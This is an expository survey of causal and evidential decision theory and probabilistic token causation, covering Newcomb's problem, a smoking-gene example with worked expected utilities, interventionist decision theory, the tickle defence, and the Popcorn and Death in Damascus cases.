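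The poison oak case seems different only because the story includes no alternative that would have given the plant a worse chance of surviving. If the gardener had been choosing between this defoliant and one that kills 99 per cent of plants, it would make sense to say that using the weaker one caused the plant to survive.

Hitchcock's proposal undermines the argument from Watson's push, but we still need to look at later events. The shot that missed the vase made the vase more likely to shatter than not firing would have, but did not shatter it. Hitchcock treats such cases as a continuing threat to probabilistic theories of token causation. He finds it "unpalatable" to suppose that the two kinds of causation are simply independent, since what an event tends to cause must bear on what it did cause. That seems right, but the vase example supports Eells's view that an event's tendency alone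 cannot settle what it caused in a particular case.

### Does a chooser need to know?

Watson chose well even if his push caused Holmes's death, because Holmes had a 10 per cent chance of dying if Watson pushed the boulder and a 90 per cent chance if he didn't. Watson did not need to know which way the boulder would fall to compare those chances. He also could not have used Eells's verdicts to decide, since they apply only after both events have happened.

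This raises a question about what "causal" means in causal decision theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), Gallow discusses a case of Brian Hedden's that seems to count against a common description of the theory among philosophers, that one should do what tends to cause good results. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. You could make the effort to throw your own rock, which would knock the other aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but you have no reason to throw, because the window will break anyway.

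In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden concludes that one should judge an act by the outcomes that would be likely if one performed it. He regards this theory as different from causal decision theory proper, and better. Hitchcock had already argued, in *What Is the "Cause" in Causal Decision Theory?* (2013), that causal decision theory uses what Lewis called causal dependence rather than token causation. Causal dependence concerns whether the chance of one event would have been different without another. Hitchcock thought this relation still deserved the name "causal".

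Gallow replies to Hedden that the founders of causal decision theory always meant it to be about what would happen if the agent performed each act. Lewis, Skyrms and the others all accepted versions stated in those terms. They occasionally wrote loosely about causing good results, but wrote far more often about what an agent can influence or control. Whether you throw your rock has no influence on whether the window breaks, so according to their theories, you should not throw it, as Hedden acknowledges.

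Hedden also objects that a person may value a walk for its own sake, and a walk does not cause itself. Gallow answers that causal decision theorists assign value to outcomes that include the act, so they count the walk's value. In both examples the two sides recommend the same choice, which suggests that much of their dispute is about what to call the theory.

There is still a reason to keep the word "causal": counterfactuals can be read in more than one way. Someone who has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem might say, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be rich." She might also say, "If I had taken one box, the prediction would have been the same, and I would have nothing." Both sound natural, but causal decision theorists need the second, which holds fixed whatever the choice does not influence.

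Gallow thinks token causation matters for praise and blame instead. If you throw the rock, you owe somebody a new window, even though the old one was about to break. In Ehring's example of the patient, the question of what to do and the question of what caused the outcome have different answers. A doctor who knows that drug B is on its way has no reason to release drug A, which fits Eells's verdict that the patient survives independently of A's release. The verdict sounds wrong only when someone asks afterwards which drug saved him.

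## How to use causal knowledge to choose an act

A doctor deciding whether to release drug A has to compare the patient's prospects if she releases it with his prospects if she doesn't. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that, for each act, she should multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the products, then choose the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

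### The formulas

Evidential decision theorists use probabilities conditional on the act. If A is an act, S a possible state of the world, and u the utility of an outcome, meaning its value to the agent, then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(S & A),

where the sum runs over all the states. The causal theory needs probabilities that ignore whatever the act merely indicates. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with chancy acts. If you don't toss a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one.

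Skyrms did without such conditionals. He separated the factors that the agent's act may influence from those it may not. Let each K be a full specification of the factors beyond her influence, and each O a specification of the others. The K-expectation of A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(O | K & A) u(O & K & A),

where the outer sum runs over the Ks and the inner sum over the Os. The inner sum gives the value of the act if K obtains, and the outer sum weights each K by how probable the agent thinks it is. Lewis's formula is shorter:

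EU(A) = Σ P(K) u(K & A).

Lewis's Ks are dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies completely how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Expanding u(K & A) into Skyrms's inner sum makes the two formulas the same.

The evidential formula can also be written with Skyrms's Ks and Os by replacing P(K) with P(K | A) in the outer sum. The two theories therefore agree whenever an act provides no evidence about anything beyond the agent's influence. When it does, the probability of an outcome can differ between the two formulas, and *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) points out that one can then always choose utilities that make the theories conflict.

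### Should a smoker worry about the gene?

The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking and lung cancer might go together because of a common genetic cause. He was wrong, but philosophers still use the idea as a test case. Suppose that half of a population carries a gene that makes both smoking and cancer more likely, and that smoking itself is harmless. These are invented figures for 1,000 people:

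| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | 225 cancers in 450 people (50%) | 25 cancers in 50 people (50%) |
| No gene | 5 cancers in 50 people (10%) | 45 cancers in 450 people (10%) |
| Everyone | 230 cancers in 500 people (46%) | 70 cancers in 500 people (14%) |

An agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth 10 − 46 = −36 and abstaining is worth −14, so she should abstain. The K-expectation uses two Ks, having the gene and lacking it, each with probability 0.5. Her probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 whatever she does, so smoking is worth −20 and abstaining −30. She should therefore smoke, and the difference of 10 is the pleasure of smoking.

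### Average effect as a reason to act

Now suppose that an agent cares only about whether some effect E happens. She gives E a utility of 1 and its absence a utility of 0, and she is deciding whether to bring about C. Skyrms's inner sum reduces to the probability of E, so

EU(C) − EU(not-C) = Σ P(K) [P(E | C, K) − P(E | not-C, K)].

If the Ks are Eells's background contexts and the probabilities are the same, the right-hand side is the average effect of C on E, which he calls the "average degree of causal significance". The evidential difference, V(C) − V(not-C), is the difference between P(E | C) and P(E | not-C). Causal decision theory thus compares the acts by C's average effect on E, while evidential decision theory uses the uncorrected correlation between C and E.

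Contextual unanimity then works like dominance. If C raises the probability of E in every context, every bracket in the sum is positive, and C has the higher K-expectation however the agent divides her confidence among the contexts. She needs to know how common each context is only when C is a mixed cause. In the earlier example of the rare gene, smoking would lower an agent's overall probability of cancer only if she were more than one-third confident that she carried the gene.

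This dependence on the weights, which Eells criticized in Dupré's account, is useful for choosing an act, because someone who is probably allergic to a drug has more reason to avoid it than someone who probably isn't.

The match with Eells's theory is loose, partly because his 1991 probabilities are objective, whereas an agent has to use her credences, or degrees of belief. In the rare-gene example, smoking raised most people's risk by 0.05 and lowered carriers' risk by 0.10, for an average effect of +0.0485. A woman whose family history makes her 50 per cent confident that she has the gene should expect smoking to change her own risk by 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.025. The population average and her K-expectation have opposite signs, but neither is mistaken. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that decision theorists often blur this distinction.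 He gives each agent a model of the population, which may be wrong, and defines both theories by the expectations that the agent calculates from it.

Eells and Skyrms also choose the partition differently. Eells starts with a single effect and holds fixed its other causes, except those that C influences, while Skyrms starts with the agent and holds fixed everything she can't influence. An agent who cares about her lungs, her savings and her marriage needs a partition that covers the causes of all three. She must also count the value of the act itself, so an act may not be worth doing even if it is a unanimous cause of something good.

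### Choosing by intervention

A causal graph offers another way to define causal decision theory. The graph for the gene example is

smoking ← gene → cancer.

If the agent's choice counts as an intervention, it removes the arrow from gene to smoking. One then replaces the ordinary conditional probability in the evidential formula, P(outcome | act), with P(outcome | do(act)). Here P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(abstain)) are both 0.3, which again gives −20 and −30. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this interventionist decision theory and traces it to Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They argued that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced, because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. Hitchcock extended their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*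 (2016).

The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for the proposal. An intervention needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph, and there may not be one. A robot whose program fully determines its acts still has decisions to make. Conversely, a random electrical fluctuation in an agent's muscles could count as an intervention, although she has no control over it.

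The remaining problem, which the post credits to Reuben Stern, arises when the agent is unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose she gives two models equal probability. In the first, an intervention and good health each have probability 0.9; in the second, each has probability 0.1. In both models, the intervention and good health are independent. But given that the intervention occurs, the probability of the first model rises to 0.9, and the probability of good health rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent who intervened for that reason would be acting on a spurious correlation.

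Stern's remedy is to treat each causal model as one of Lewis's Ks and weight it by the agent's unconditional credence. The post's stronger claim is that this makes the do-operator unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the million is in the box in one model and not in another, and taking both boxes is better in each. If that is right, causal graphs help an agent choose mainly by specifying the Ks.

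### Why Eells kept the evidential theory

Eells gave the causal formulas a chapter of his 1982 book, where he argued that an evidential approach, if it succeeded, would have important advantages over them. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes one such advantage and refers readers to Eells for discussion. The evidential formula gives the same answer however one divides the states, but a causal formula needs the right division. The student who thought studying was wasted effort had in effect used passing and failing as the Ks. To see the mistake, she must already know that studying affects whether she passes.

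The evidential theory therefore requires less of the agent, provided that its recommendations are acceptable. The earlier example of country smokers and city non-smokers suggests how they could be. Smokers in that example had less cancer overall, so a naive evidential theorist would take up smoking to avoid cancer. But a woman who lives in the country knows that she does. Once she conditions on this, her smoking is no further evidence about the air she breathes, and the misleading correlation disappears.

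An agent can't feel her own genes in this way, but she may be able to feel their effects. Suppose that the gene leads to smoking only through a craving, which 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of other people have, and that nearly everyone with the craving smokes and nearly nobody else does. An agent who notices the craving in herself has a 46 per cent chance of cancer whether she smokes or not. Smoking is still worth −36, but abstaining is now worth −46 instead of −14, because the craving is evidence of the gene even if she abstains. If she notices that she has no craving, smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −14. Either way, the evidential theory now agrees with the causal theory. As Vassend explains, the craving lies on the path from gene to smoking in the causal graph, so holding it fixed has the same result as holding the gene fixed.

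Not every case comes with a craving or, in the example that gave the tickle defence its name, a tickle. Eells's more general argument was that a rational agent always has beliefs and desires, and that a common cause can affect her choice only through these. If R is a full description of them, the argument runs as follows:

1. Given R, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes: P(smoke | R & gene) = P(smoke | R & no gene).
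2. Independence is symmetric, so for an agent who knows R, smoking is no evidence of the gene: P(gene | R & smoke) = P(gene | R & abstain).
3. Only the gene connects smoking with cancer, so smoking is no evidence of cancer either: P(cancer | R & smoke) = P(cancer | R & abstain).

One might object to the first step because the gene could instead influence which decision rule she follows. According to Khan, Eells answered that a rational agent would expect whatever made her rational, such as her training, to outweigh any such influence.

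Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Others define Newcomb's problem so that the defence can't apply. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, for example, requires that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, affect how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given her choice.

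### Correlated slips

The third step assumes that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, but some common causes don't. When two billiard balls collide, the directions in which they roll away can remain correlated even given that the collision took place. In their 1986 defence, Eells and Sober therefore relied on claims about rational deliberation instead of claims about causality.

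In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) identifies three such claims. The first is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this. The second is that she is sufficiently aware of her beliefs, desires and deliberation. The third is that if she sometimes fails to do what she has chosen, she must regard her slips as symmetric, meaning that, given the state of the world, she is as likely to do A after choosing not-A as to do not-A after choosing A.

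Armendt doubts the first two claims but concentrates on the third, using a case of Bas van Fraassen's. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. Suppose both serve four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does. According to the tickle defence, a prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the other's choice from his own. But van Fraassen adds that a prisoner may fail to carry out his choice, and that the two men's failures are highly correlated.

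Suppose each prisoner has chosen to confess, has a 1 per cent chance of staying silent by mistake, and always slips when the other does. Then one prisoner's silence is a sure sign that the other is also silent. Measured in years of prison, the evidential value of silence is −1 and that of confessing is −4, so the evidential theory favours silence. Knowing his own beliefs and desires doesn't change this for the prisoner, because they don't cause the slips.

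Eells and Sober replied that an agent who thinks his act will fit the correlation however he deliberates should not regard his problem as one for rational choice. They conceded that the causal theory does better when slips are correlated, but only "to the extent that" standards of rational decision are out of place. Armendt answers that slips can be asymmetric without making deliberation pointless. That seems right, since each prisoner in the example does what he has chosen 99 per cent of the time, which is about as much control as most people have over most things. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, finds it hard to imagine what would make both men slip together, since a stroke or a truth drug would be unlikely to affect one man only when it also affected the other. But he adds that the case only has to be possible.

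### Deliberating step by step

Another difficulty is how an agent comes to know R. Skyrms modelled deliberation as gradual, with the agent becoming more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. He assumed that the correlation between act and state fades as she becomes certain what she will do. Someone who begins undecided about Newcomb's problem therefore moves towards taking one box until the correlation is so weak that the two acts are equally good. She stops there, nearly sure that she will take one box.

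Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, retains most of this model but lets the correlation keep fading for as long as the agent reflects. With the usual prizes, the acts tie when the million is 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop reflecting at that point. If she continues, the gap shrinks further and she takes both boxes, as Eells said she would.

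Huttegger restricts this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. Someone who believes that the predictor understands her better than she understands herself may never lose the correlation. The restriction matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential theory favours one box if a gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point remains. In the gene example, the theory favours smoking once the gap in the probability of cancer falls below 10 percentage points.

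Even complete independence may not be enough when no act is dominant. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, you are in a cinema and almost sure that the popcorn has sold out. You believe that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement only when there is popcorn, and that you will almost certainly go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences you. Going is therefore a sign that there is popcorn, so its evidential value is high. As you become confident that you will go, you become confident that there is popcorn, until the probability of popcorn is the same whether you go or stay. By then you are convinced that there is popcorn, though you started with good reason to think there was none. In *The popcorn problem*, Eells (1989) denied that this is a genuine counterexample.

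Sobel's case shows why it matters that two-boxing is dominant. Going to the lobby is better in one state and worse in the other, so the choice depends on how the states are weighted, as with a mixed cause. The tickle defence makes P(K | A) equal to P(K), but it does not ensure that P(K) has the right value after deliberation.

Khan finds a similar limit in a story about Tereza, who learns in Damascus that Death will come for her tomorrow. Death reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival has a utility of 10, and fleeing lowers her utility by 1. On a plausible version of Huttegger's model, she ends up thinking that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying then has an expected utility of 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. Under James Joyce's version of causal decision theory, she instead chooses at random, fleeing with a probability of 0.474.

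### Could decisions explain causes?

So far, we have started from causal knowledge and used it to choose acts. Hitchcock (1996), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, explores the opposite order. He observes that causal decision theory and probabilistic theories of causation both remove spurious correlations by conditioning on a carefully chosen partition. Causal decision theorists can explain this form by saying that their theory is meant to measure the expected effects of acts, but that does not show why a theory of causation should have the same form. Hitchcock asks whether a more basic theory of decision could explain it.

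Such an explanation might begin with the formula for average effect. Suppose that an agent wants only E and that bringing about C has no drawbacks. If C is a positive cause of E in Eells's sense, she should bring it about whatever her credences about the background contexts. If C is a mixed cause, whether she should do so depends on those credences. One could try to reverse this and say that a positive cause just is something that everyone who wanted only the effect would have reason to bring about.

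The explanation would be circular if it used Skyrms's or Lewis's formula, since both define the Ks by what the agent's acts can influence. It would need a decision theory that gives good advice without using causal notions. Huttegger discusses one possible basis for such a theory, Frank Ramsey's thesis that from an agent's own point of view, her present choice is never evidence about the past. Eells's evidential theory is another candidate, because its formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities. But his 1982 defence of it requires the agent to believe that a common cause affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, which is itself a causal belief.
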